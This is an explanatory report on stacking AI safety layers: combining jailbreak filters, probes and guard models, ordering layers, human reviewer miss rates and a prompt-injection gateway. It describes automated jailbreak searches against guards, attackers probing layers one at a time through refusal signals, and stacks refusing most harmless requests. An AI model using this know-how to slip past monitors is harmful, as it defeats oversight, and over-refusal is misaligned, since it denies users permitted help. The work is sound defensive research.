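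The AI grader that decided which answers were harmful is another source of error. It judged each answer five times, and the majority verdict counted. One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers, mostly doubtful ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher found 494 of them harmful, while the automated graders found 402. Attacks may therefore have succeeded somewhat more often than the table shows. With the human labels, the control fell to 0.594 and all fifteen pairs were below it.

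Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured the joint miss rate directly by sending every layer the same 800 messages, which came from the long search, and counting how many each layer stopped. The likelihood filter and the early probe stopped none, so each message had the same result with either layer, and φ was 1. Neither layer had done anything, but a tester might conclude from this φ that they had the same weakness. Sending the same messages to the undefended model shows which layers are inactive. This comparison used only one run of the search.

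### Predictions against the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a stack's performance by counting the requests for which the long search had beaten each of its layers separately. They then ran the long search against the assembled stack. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood and token-anomaly filters** | 65% | 72% | 72% |
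| **Early and middle probes** | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| **Middle probe and refusal prompt** | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| **Token-anomaly filter and copy-and-vote** | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| **All six layers without the guard model** | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| **All seven layers** | 2% | 2% | 3% |

In each of the first five rows, the stack let through 7 to 10 percentage points more attempts than predicted, a statistically significant gap. None of the four pairs did better than its better layer alone. The six-layer stack beat its best layer, copy-and-vote, by 7.4 points, but the predicted gain was 17.4. Even that smaller gain is uncertain, because the margins of error for the stack and for copy-and-vote alone overlap. The last row can't show whether the prediction holds, because the guard model alone already stopped 97% of attempts.

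Alotaibi and Ahmed put the gaps down to layers that interact. Luck in the attacks is probably a large part of the explanation too. The long search succeeds on 74% of requests when there is no safeguard, and two runs agree at a φ of 0.62. By the formula for φ, both runs succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

of requests. A tester who mistook those two runs for tests of two different layers would predict that the pair lowers attack success from 74% to 67%, although no layer exists. That is almost exactly the prediction for the three pairs that did nothing. The method counts a request as stopped if any one of the separate searches happened to fail, and with six layers there are six chances for that to happen.

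The choice of prediction method therefore matters a great deal. These are three ways to predict the six-layer stack from the same figures:

| Method | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six layers' success rates | 14% |
| Count requests that beat every layer separately | 47% |
| Start from 74% and apply each layer's relative reduction | 64% |
| **Measured on the assembled stack** | **57%** |

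Multiplying the six rates gives a badly wrong result because it counts the model's own refusals six times. The third method counts them once. For example, copy-and-vote lowers attack success from 74% to 65%, so the method multiplies whatever the other layers let through by 0.65/0.74, or about 0.88. Its predictions come within two points of the measured figure for each of the four pairs. This is a weak test, since most of these layers did nothing alone and the method correctly predicts that they do nothing in pairs. Still, the result suggests that a tester who multiplies miss rates should first measure the model without safeguards and then treat the model as a layer of its own.

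### Guards that each do some work

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, pairing layers could add little because no pair contained two layers that worked well against the long search. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, used the veto rule to combine guards that each stopped a large share of attacks. They chose their five attacks for working well on undefended models, not for defeating particular guards.

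The next table shows how much attack success remained with safeguards in place, as a percentage of the success without them. Each prediction is the product of the two separate figures.

| Combination | Left by each alone | Product predicts | Left by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PromptGuard and WildGuard, checking requests** | 46.0% and 20.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| **Llama Guard and WildGuard, checking answers** | 33.0% and 29.2% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
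| **One pair checking requests, another checking answers** | 17.7% and 16.3% | 2.9% | 5.4% |

Every combination clearly outperformed the better of its two guards, so these guards were worth stacking. Attack success was still between 1.4 and 1.9 times as high as the product predicts, though some of the excess probably comes from averaging over five attacks of unequal difficulty. Luo and Han's figures start from the undefended model, so they don't count its refusals twice. The product was a much better guide here than the 14% above.

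Checking answers as well as requests cut the remaining attacks from 17.7% to 5.4%. However, the experiment did not adapt its attacks to the guards, so these figures probably overstate how well the combinations work. Luo and Han add that layers at different stages may also affect each other.

### Harmless requests

The drawback of stacking was much clearer on harmless requests. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60 of the 100 requests were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, those 60 plus 23 others that no layer refused alone.

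Nobody was rewording these requests, so the prediction didn't depend on luck in a search, and the figures were the same in all three runs. The layers must have affected each other, and together they cause refusals that none of them causes alone. The refusal prompt and copy-and-vote change what the model receives, which alters the internal activity that the probes then read.

The stack's 83% refusal rate is higher than its parts predict. If the layers refused independently, the rate would be about 68%. Simple multiplication gives 81%, but it counts the undefended model's own refusals, 8% of requests, seven times. The layers' separate refusals also overlap, which should have lowered the rate to 60%. Combining the layers added more refusals than this overlap removed.

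In a separate set of 400 harmless requests, 90% were refused by at least one layer tested alone, and the full stack refused 398. The requests in both sets sound risky, and the undefended model refuses 16% of the second set, so a stack like this would refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic, but it would still be useless to most customers. The six layers without the guard model refused 82% of the 100 harmless requests and lowered attack success only from 74% to 57%. The guard model alone refused 26% of those requests and lowered attack success to 3%.

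Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned each filter and probe to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but 26% of the risky-sounding requests went unanswered with the middle probe, compared with 8% without it. A false alarm rate measured on one kind of traffic can therefore greatly underestimate the rate on another, even with a single layer.

The extra processing that defences require sometimes adds up as expected. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) put four defences around an AI agent's memory and measured how much more text the models had to process on harmless conversations. One defence added 1.5%, another 3.0%, and all four together 4.5%. The other two never call a model and never blocked anything. Accuracy didn't fall measurably with any single defence or with all four. Defences that rarely act have few chances to interfere with each other, so this result is weak evidence about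 layers that rewrite every message.

### A different attack changes the ranking

The guard model's 3%, which looked like the strongest result in the experiment, depended on the attack. The short search got past the guard model in 19% of attempts with about a thirtieth of the messages. Since it used fewer messages, its higher success rate must come from the kind of message it produces.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard model still stopped 81% of the short search's attempts. However, 78% failed even against the undefended model, so the guard model lowered the success rate only from 22% to 19%. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the long search, lowered it to 7%. A company that had tested only with the long search would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt.

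A real attacker can try both methods. Of the 300 attempts against the guard model, the long search alone succeeded in 6, the short search alone in 55, and both in 3. At least one method therefore succeeded in 64 attempts, or 21%, seven times the long search's rate of 3%. Using the higher of the two success rates for each layer, 19% here, is a simple precaution, but it slightly understates the risk from an attacker who uses both.

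The short search did confirm the result about pairs. Its control φ was lower (0.296), and only one of the fifteen pairs without the guard model exceeded it, by 0.030. The three control values ranged from 0.178 to 0.402, so the excess was again well within the noise. Difficulty explained 48% of the association instead of 71%, so the share depends on the attack as well as on how difficulty is defined.

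### A model that refuses more

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the long search on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small open model from 2023 that refuses much more readily. Without safeguards, the search succeeded on about 15% of requests, and the model already refused half of the 100 harmless requests.

The prediction was also too optimistic for this model. The six layers without the guard model let through 6.3% of attempts, against a predicted 1.3%. They were no better than the refusal prompt alone, which let through 5.3%. Luck probably matters even more here, because with a control φ of about 0.30, two searches of an undefended model would both succeed on only about 6% of requests, compared with 15% for one search.

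The third prediction method, which starts from the undefended model, fails on this model. The search did better against several single layers than against no layer, partly because those searches happened to find stronger messages. A relative reduction is meaningful only if the undefended model faced an equally strong attack.

Several other comparisons were impossible because too few attacks succeeded. The three control values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, so far apart that no pair of layers could be distinguished from them. The first two runs alone gave a control of 0.504 with no pair above it, which would have looked like clear confirmation of the result on Vicuna, but the third run removed that apparent confirmation. This control therefore needs more than two runs. The false refusal test was also uninformative, because the seven-layer stack refused every harmless request in both sets.

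The seven-layer stack also stopped all 300 attacks. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, and that limit applies only to this search. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that a pipeline that had held conventional attacks to a 0% success rate let through 71% of attacks that targeted its stages one after another.

Results from the second model also show why a block rate is a poor measure of protection. The middle probe stopped 514 of 800 attack messages, but the results with and without it were almost the same (φ = 0.965) because nearly all the messages it stopped would have failed against the model anyway. The token-anomaly filter stopped only 295, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded.

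### What the revised paper changed

Yang compared the correlations between AI judges with an earlier measurement, a φ of 0.30 to 0.75 across fifteen pairs of safeguards, from the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. Yang's reference lists four authors and an older title, *Layered LLM defenses as an ensemble*, but it leads to the same preprint record. Yang's paper dates from October 2026, between the first version of 31 August and the revision of 17 November, so Yang cited the only version that existed.

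The revision reversed one of the main results:

| Vicuna, long search | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the search | 1 | 3 |
| φ for pairs without the guard model | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Control φ without safeguards | Not measured | 0.62 |
| Six-layer stack, predicted | 19% | 47% |
| Six-layer stack, measured | 0% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, predicted and measured | 52% and 81% | 60% and 83% |

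One cause is a flaw in the first version, where searches against different layers could follow the same random path. If neither layer interfered, both searches produced the same messages, so their results agreed for a reason unrelated to the layers. The revision gave every search its own random path and checked that no two shared one.

The first version also set the filters' thresholds using the same 100 harmless requests on which it later counted false refusals. With those thresholds, the token-anomaly filter let through 35% of attacks and looked like the second-best layer, behind the guard model, but it let through 74%, the same as no filter, when the thresholds came from a separate collection.

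Between the two versions, the measured result for the six-layer stack went from far better than predicted to clearly worse. The first version's search found no message that got past all six layers, though Alotaibi and his co-authors noted that this didn't prove that none existed. Because the thresholds and the searches both changed, the papers don't show how much each contributed to the reversal. The result for harmless requests barely changed. In both versions, the stack refused over 20 points more of them than predicted from its separate layers.

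The first version recommended using φ to choose layers and then testing the assembled stack, as Yang does. The revision keeps the second step but finds that φ couldn't rank these safeguards, because no pair differed clearly from the control. Yang's comparison of rules and judges is more reliable, since every layer read the same fixed actions and no search added random variation to the results. Yang also tried and rejected a looser test, a φ reliably below 0.30. That test has a further weakness, because 0.30 was the smallest φ in the first version.

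## Does the order of the layers matter?

In many stacks, the layers stop the same attacks in any order. Order matters when a layer's behavior depends on what ran before it, which is true of some filters and often true of human reviewers.

### When order changes only the cost

A layer is fixed if it gives the same verdict on a case wherever it runs. Under the veto rule, a case gets past a stack of fixed layers only if every layer passes it, so the order of the layers doesn't affect the stack's misses or false alarms. This holds however strongly the layers' misses are correlated.

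The order of the layers changes how many blocks each one appears to contribute. A stack usually stops checking a case once a layer blocks it, so the logs record a block only for that layer. In the earlier example of layers A and B, the logs would show 80 blocks for B if it ran first and only 8 if it ran second.

Order also changes the cost. Suppose a small filter costs 1 unit per case and passes 90% of cases, and a large AI judge costs 5 units and passes 30%. With the filter first, each case costs 1 unit, and the 90% that pass cost another 5, for an average of 5.5. With the judge first, the average is 5 + 0.3 × 1, or 5.3. The more expensive layer should go first here because it passes so few cases on to the filter.

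Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove the general rule for independent layers, which is to run them in increasing order of

cost / (1 − pass rate)

This ratio is the number of units a layer uses per blocked case. It is 1 / 0.1 = 10 for the filter and 5 / 0.7, or about 7.1, for the judge, so the judge goes first.

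The proof compares two neighbouring layers with costs c₁ and c₂ and pass rates p₁ and p₂. All the cases that reach the pair go through the first layer, but only those it passes go through the second:

- Layer 1 first: c₁ + p₁ × c₂
- Layer 2 first: c₂ + p₂ × c₁

Running layer 1 first costs no more if c₁ + p₁c₂ ≤ c₂ + p₂c₁. Rearranging gives c₁(1 − p₂) ≤ c₂(1 − p₁), and dividing both sides by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) gives

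c₁ / (1 − p₁) ≤ c₂ / (1 − p₂)

Swapping the pair doesn't affect any other layer. Earlier layers have already run, and later layers receive the same share of the cases, p₁ × p₂, either way. So swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order saves money, and repeated swaps lead to the order in the rule.

Paranjape and colleagues also simulated 500 pipelines of 50 filters each. Running the cheapest or the strictest filter first never beat the rule, and running the strictest first was occasionally extremely expensive. Like the proof, the simulation assumes the filters are independent, so it is weak evidence about real filters.

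A judge might block 70% of cases in a queue of suspicious requests, but nearly everything passes in ordinary traffic, so the order hardly affects the cost there. If the filter blocks 1% of cases and the judge 3%, the average cost per case is 5.95 units with the filter first and 5.97 with the judge first. Running both layers on every case costs 6 units, so either order saves at most 0.05 units, much less than routing saves.

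Some orders are also impossible. An output classifier can't run until the model has answered.

### Ordering filters that block the same cases

Database researchers have studied what happens when layers aren't independent, because their systems also run records through a series of filters that often discard the same records.

*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) orders filters by choosing them one at a time. The first is the filter that blocks the most cases per unit of processing time. Each later choice is the filter that blocks the most cases per unit of time among those that all the earlier filters passed.

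Their example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of request. Nine of ten filters are identical and pass only kinds 1 to 49. The tenth passes only kinds 50 to 100. Each identical filter blocks 51% of requests and the tenth blocks 49%, so a company that assumes the filters are independent runs the nine identical ones first. But after the first of these, the other eight block nothing. A request goes through 5.41 filters on average, compared with 1.49 if the tenth filter runs second.

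Yang's results give a more realistic case. Of the dangerous actions Opus missed, the written rules caught far more than Haiku did. So if Opus runs first, the rules should run next even if they cost as much as Haiku, at least for catching dangerous actions.

Babu and colleagues proved that their method never takes more than four times as much processing time as the best possible order if the traffic is stable. For 20 filters the limit is 2.35 times, and in their experiments the method usually found the best order. Munagala, Babu and colleagues studied the underlying problem in *The pipelined set cover problem* (2005). It is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, but a company with five layers can compare all 120 orders.

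The earlier proof finds the most efficient order of independent filters by swapping neighbours. This shortcut also fails when filters are correlated, because a system that only considers such swaps can get stuck in an order that uses many times more resources than necessary.

Babu and colleagues' method of collecting data may be the most useful idea for AI safeguards. When a filter blocks a case, their system sometimes runs the remaining filters anyway and records which would also have blocked it. An AI company could do the same with a random sample of blocked requests. Otherwise its logs won't include later layers' decisions on those requests, so nobody can calculate how much the layers overlap. With the sample, an analyst can estimate the overlap and how much computation each order would take, without running the stack again.

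Babu and colleagues assume that the filters are commutative, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the final result. Putting such filters in a poor order wastes money but lets no extra attacks through.

### Layers that can't trade places

If a layer rewrites its input, changing the order of the layers can change the result. In the earlier umbrella example, the word filter stopped nothing because the paraphraser ran before it. If the word filter runs first, it blocks all 100 messages. Sometimes it's better for the rewriting layer to run first. For example, if attackers hide a forbidden word in a code, the word filter can catch it only after another layer decodes the message. If a filter takes little compute, the safest choice is often to run it twice, on the original text and on the rewritten text.

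Other layers depend on an earlier layer's label. For example, a check that requires two people to approve dangerous actions must run after the layer that labels actions as dangerous or routine. The check also inherits that layer's mistakes, because an action wrongly labelled as routine is never sent for a second approval.

The effect of a layer that keeps a count can also depend on its position. Suppose a rate limit allows each user ten messages an hour. If it runs first, an attacker gets ten attempts an hour. If it runs last and counts only the messages that reach it, messages blocked by earlier layers don't count toward the limit, so he can test those layers as often as he likes.

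Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, describe a stack with all of these complications. Five AI agents run a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sends them messages and tries to make them cause an accident. There are ten optional guardrails, which run in a fixed order:

| Position | Guardrail |
|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the sender's signature against a list |
| 2 | Checks whether the sender's role permits this class of action |
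| 3 | Requires two people for high-class actions |
| 4 | Requires the agent to cite a procedure |
| 5 | Requires disclosure when someone uses urgency to escalate a request |
| 6 | Prevents changes to procedure documents |
| 7 | Gives a safety advisor a separate way to veto actions |
| 8 | Blocks safety bypasses and the silencing of certain alarms |
| 9 | Limits the number of messages from each sender |
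| 10 | Combines the other guardrails into one setting |

The numbering here follows the paper's main list, since an appendix numbers some of the guardrails differently. Several guardrails depend on a classifier, written in ordinary code, that gives each action an authority class. The simulator won't start if someone turns on a guardrail without another one it needs, a sensible precaution for any stack with such dependencies.

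Lee and colleagues put the lock on forbidden actions after the safety advisor so that nobody can get a forbidden action approved by overriding the advisor's veto. In one of the simulator's settings, the senior operator can override that veto by giving a documented reason. If every veto were final, the lock would work equally well in any position. Its position matters only if someone can override another layer's block, so a layer that nobody may overrule should come after the layers that someone may overrule.

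The rate limit comes near the end but counts every incoming message, so an attacker's blocked attempts still count toward the limit. The drawback of placing it late is that the earlier layers have to process a flood of messages before the limit stops it.

Order can help an attacker even when all the layers are fixed. Lee and colleagues' attacker learns after each message whether a layer blocked it and which one. If a stack stops at the first layer that blocks a message, he can work on the first layer until a message gets past it, then start on the second. He may also be able to guess which layer blocked a message by how quickly the refusal came. He learns much less from a stack that runs every layer on every message and always gives the same refusal, but that stack loses the computation saved by stopping early.

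Lee and colleagues tested all ten guardrails together or none, always in this order, so their results don't show how much the order matters. To test its own stack, a company could run the same recorded cases through each pair of layers in both orders and compare the verdicts and the output text. Five layers have only ten pairs. If swapping the layers makes no difference for any pair, all 120 orders are equivalent, because swaps between neighbours can turn any order into any other. A test on recorded cases can still miss rare exceptions, and it can't show what an attacker would learn from the order.

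### A reviewer who comes after a filter

Under the cost rule, human review nearly always comes last. If a reviewer costs a thousand times as much per case as a filter, the filter should go first unless it blocks less than a thousandth as many cases as the reviewer would. Reviewers therefore see the traffic in which harmful cases are rarest.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful, and a filter removes 90 of them without blocking any harmless ones. A reviewer reads the remaining cases, catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones.

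| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases to read** | 10,000 | 9,910 |
| **Harmful cases among them** | 100 | 10 |
| **Correct alarms** | 90 | 9 |
| **False alarms** | 495 | 495 |
| **Share of alarms that are correct** | 15.4% | 1.8% |

The reviewer is as good as before, with the same 90% and 5% rates. The share of its alarms that were correct fell because the filter left fewer harmful cases to find. A manager who judged reviewers by that share would wrongly conclude that this one had got worse.

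If the reviewer went first, 15.4% of the reviewer's alarms would again be correct, but the stack would perform the same. It would still raise 495 false alarms and, if the two layers are independent, stop about 99 of the 100 harmful cases. The reviewer would have 90 more cases to read, which would take slightly longer.

The low share is still a problem for whoever has to act on the alarms. That person now deals with 55 false alarms for each real one instead of between five and six, and may stop taking alarms seriously.

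### People miss more when harmful cases are rare

Psychologists have good evidence that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so human reviewers don't have the fixed miss rate we have assumed so far.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since found the same effect with baggage scans, skin lesions and road hazards.

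Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade press report, describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe. Specialists missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. The difficulty of the cancers therefore can't explain the gap.

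The effect seems to continue at even lower rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport security game, who searched for 78 illegal items, spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, the filter in the example moves the share of harmful cases the reviewer sees between similar rates, from 1% to 0.1%.

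The game also suggests that people adjust to how often each kind of item appears. If so, a filter that removes nearly all requests about weapons could make reviewers worse at noticing the remaining ones, even if they still find plenty of fraud.

Suppose the filter catches 90 of 100 harmful cases and makes the reviewer miss 30% of the rest, up from 10%. Three cases then get past both layers instead of one, so the product rule underestimates the misses by a factor of three, even though the layers share no weakness. The reviewer adds seven catches instead of nine. A test in which half of the cases are harmful would not show this effect and would give the reviewer's 10% miss rate.

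All these tasks involve looking at pictures. Reviewers of AI systems mostly read conversations and records of what an agent did, so the size of the effect may differ. Some of the misses also come from haste, since people in one laboratory experiment caught mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

### Planting known cases

The rare-target effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed. Showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at didn't help, and neither did making them wait before answering or splitting the picture in two. Filming people improved their searching in general but didn't reduce the effect. Studies have found mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces it.

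Planting known targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition they mixed in 50 extra pictures that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards whether they had found it. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, with hardly any false alarms. A block of extra pictures halfway through, half of them with a T, helped about as much.

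Further experiments suggested that the students did better because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, the planted pictures helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often.

Airports already plant fake weapons in baggage scans, mainly to train and monitor staff. An AI company could similarly plant harmful cases among those its reviewers read. In the example, 90 planted cases would bring the share of harmful cases back to 1% and give the reviewer less than 1% more to read. The planted cases would also let the company directly measure the reviewer's miss rate in its actual position among the layers.

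Choosing which cases to plant is difficult because they should resemble the ones that get past the filter, which the company knows least about. Planting requests that the filter easily catches might train reviewers to look for the wrong things. Past incidents and successful test attacks on the filter are probably better sources.

### A randomised trial of reading order

Two reviewers can also miss the same cases because both are tired when they review them. English breast screening was a good place to test this because two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches and in the same order. If readers become less alert during a batch, both will be least alert for the same women, so reversing the order for one reader should make their misses overlap less.

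In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of reading order at 46 screening centres with almost 1.2 million women. A computer randomly assigned each batch of mammograms to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| **Women with cancer detected** | 0.88% | 0.87% |
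| **Women recalled for more tests** | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| **Readers disagreed** | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and its margin of error rules out a gain of that size.

Reversing the order didn't help because, contrary to expectation, readers were as likely to detect cancer in the fortieth woman of a batch as in the first. They also recalled fewer women as they went on, 6.4% at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the fortieth woman, so they raised fewer false alarms.

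Batches of 40 take only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for people to lose concentration. At many centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the software concealed that decision. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) notes that only four of the 608 studies indexed on the subject had looked for declining vigilance in real working conditions, and their results were mixed.

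The trial is consistent with the research on rare targets, because cancer was equally rare in both groups and the trial tested the effect of fatigue rather than rarity. For a company with two human reviewers, reversing one queue takes little effort, but the trial gives little reason to expect a benefit in short sessions.

### Checkers who know the first answer

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the same trial's records to ask whether the first reader's decision influences the second. They compared second readers who could see that decision with those who couldn't.

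| Woman's first screening | Second reader recalls, first decision visible | Second reader recalls, first decision hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader recalled her** | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| **First reader didn't recall her** | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers were more likely to raise an alarm when they could see that the first reader had raised one, but seeing that the first reader had found nothing made no difference. This slightly eases the earlier worry that reviewers will check a case less carefully if they know three classifiers have passed it, although reviewers may trust a machine more or less than a colleague.

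A second reader who agrees too readily with a false alarm also causes harm. When two readers disagree, a third reader or a group decides. If the second reader goes along with the false alarm, the case usually skips this step and the woman has unnecessary tests. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the first decision was hidden from the second reader and 20.6% where it was visible. Readers found cancer in about the same share of all women either way.

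These figures compare centres that chose their own procedures rather than being randomly assigned them. The first readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader couldn't see their decisions. Hiding the decisions can't have caused this, so the centres must have differed in other ways. Results were similar at the six centres that used both procedures. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study without a third reader, in which hiding the first decision had a clearer benefit. The two readers found 83% of cancers when it was hidden and 76% when it was visible.

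A second reader who works independently can add a good deal. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader found 616 cancers in 99,013 screenings, and the second found 82 more. The second reader's finds required 612 extra recalls, or more than seven per cancer, compared with fewer than five for the first reader. This lower success rate is expected, because the first reader had already found most of the cancers, so they were rarer among the remaining screenings.

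Keeping checks separate is hard in hospitals. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses independently, without hearing from the first nurse what to expect. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got such a check. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse gave the second some of the information beforehand, such as the drug's name.

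Those required checks made no detectable difference to the error rate, which was 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. Adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards didn't change the conclusion. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average, and the researchers estimated the cost at about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

The shared information may not be to blame. When a check was optional in the same study, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, even though almost none of these checks were independent either. Perhaps nurses asked for a check when they were unsure and then took it more seriously, but this is only a plausible explanation because the checks weren't assigned at random. There were also too few independent checks to show whether they would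 have worked better.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review of the research, notes that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent. A company with an AI stack may likewise record that a person approved a case without recording that the screen showed them a classifier's verdict and a summary of its reasons.

The simplest remedy is to hide the earlier verdict until reviewers have written down their own. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to show it first, because a summary saves time and can point to a detail the reviewer would have missed. They could still hide it in a random share of cases and compare the results to measure how much reviewers' judgement depends on the previous layer.

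Hiding the verdict doesn't fully work when reviewers receive only flagged cases, because they can infer that another layer found each case suspicious. Mixing in randomly chosen cases, as OpenAI does for Layer 1, would weaken that signal, as long as reviewers can't tell which cases are random.

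## How much can a stage add when it sees only forwarded cases?

A routed stage can't catch anything that earlier layers don't forward. It may have little influence even over the cases it receives, because other rules in the stack can decide them regardless of its verdict. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured this influence in a gateway that their own research group built. The most common test is to switch a stage off and count what changes. For one stage of this gateway, the results of that test differed by a factor of 56.

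### A gateway that forwards its doubtful cases

The gateway, BARBICAN, sits between an AI model and the outside tools it uses, and checks text for prompt injections. One tier looks for known attack patterns, and another scores how closely a text resembles typical attacks. A third tier sets two thresholds for that score. If a text scores between them, the gateway forwards it to the fourth tier, a small classifier called the arbitrator. The gateway fails closed, meaning it blocks any text still unresolved after that. It also runs a final check on texts it is about to allow, although its documentation lists only the four tiers.

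In a test on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, the gateway stopped 80.7% of the attacks and blocked 4.2% of the harmless prompts. It forwarded 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator. Of these, 96.8% were attacks, compared with 30% of the prompts it didn't forward.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then ran four kinds of experiment on the arbitrator:

- Deletion switches the stage off.
- Substitution leaves the stage in place but replaces all its verdicts with the same fixed one.
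- Repair corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else.
- Transplant puts a different, stronger classifier in its place.

### What "switched off" means

Deleting the arbitrator means deciding what happens to the prompts it would have judged. The gateway could allow them, leave them unresolved, or treat them all as attacks, as it normally does when the arbitrator breaks down.

| Experiment | Treatment of the forwarded prompts | Decisions changed |
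|---|---|---|
| **Deletion** | Allowed, subject to the final check | 674 |
| **Deletion** | Left unresolved, with no verdict | 135 |
| **Deletion** | Treated as attacks, as in a breakdown | 12 |
| **Substitution** | Every verdict is "attack" | 12 |
| **Substitution** | Every verdict is "harmless" | 140 |

The figure of 674 comes mostly from parts of the gateway other than the arbitrator. When the gateway allowed all the forwarded prompts, its final check blocked 6,767 of them again and 686 got through. The arbitrator had already been releasing 12 of those 686, so 674 decisions changed, and all but one of the changes let an attack through. A conventional study would report that the arbitrator catches 673 attacks. In the breakdown version, the only change is that the gateway blocks the 12 attacks the arbitrator had been releasing, so the system does slightly better without its arbitrator.

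Substitution doesn't have this ambiguity, because the forwarding rule and the rules for unresolved prompts stay in force. The arbitrator's verdict can make a difference only on the 12 + 140 = 152 prompts for which the two fixed verdicts lead to different outcomes. These are about 2% of the prompts it receives.

### The most a routed stage can contribute

Suppose a stage labels each forwarded case "attack" or "harmless". The stack blocks any case labeled "attack". It releases a case labeled "harmless" only if its release rule permits that, and otherwise the case stays unresolved and the stack blocks it. The stage's verdict therefore affects the outcome only for cases that the rule would release after a "harmless" verdict, which we call releasable.

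Let H be the number of releasable cases that are harmless and K the number that are attacks. If every verdict is "attack", the stack blocks all of them, which is right for K cases and wrong for H. A real classifier can improve on this only by releasing harmless cases, so it adds at most H correct decisions. If every verdict is "harmless", the stack is right for H cases and wrong for K, and a real classifier can add at most K by blocking attacks. Compared with the better of the two fixed verdicts, the stage therefore adds at most

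min(H, K)

For BARBICAN's arbitrator, K was 152 and H was zero, so a fixed "attack" verdict, which requires no computation, would have made as many correct decisions as a perfect classifier.

Two things reduced H. Nearly all the forwarded prompts were attacks and only 237 were harmless, so the arbitrator could add at most 237 correct decisions. The release rule then prevented all 237 of those decisions. BARBICAN's designers had made the rule strict so that an AI classifier couldn't clear a threat on its own.

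A strict rule can have this effect even when many of the forwarded cases are harmless. On a separate set of 2,003 prompts from public collections, the gateway forwarded 323, of which only 44% were attacks. When a stronger classifier replaced the arbitrator, it correctly labelled 114 of the harmless prompts, but the gateway still blocked all 114.

The limit is exact if the release rule uses the verdict but not the classifier's confidence, the stage doesn't affect cases it never receives, and one case doesn't influence how the stack treats later ones. One rule in BARBICAN breaks the last condition, but it changed at most one decision in the experiments on the arbitrator.

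### A repaired classifier and a stronger one

A setting meant for a different family of models garbled the arbitrator's input by putting markers for unknown words between the real words. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured the damage with the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The arbitrator's AUC was 0.39, and correcting the setting raised it to 0.86.

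With the repaired classifier, the gateway stopped 41 fewer attacks than before and blocked the same number of harmless prompts. The classifier returned "harmless" 2,747 times, up from 1,342, and about 93% of those 2,747 verdicts were wrong because almost everything it received was an attack. The gateway released 53 prompts because of these verdicts, up from 12, and all 53 were attacks. The classifier also correctly identified more than 180 harmless prompts, but the gateway could not release any of them.

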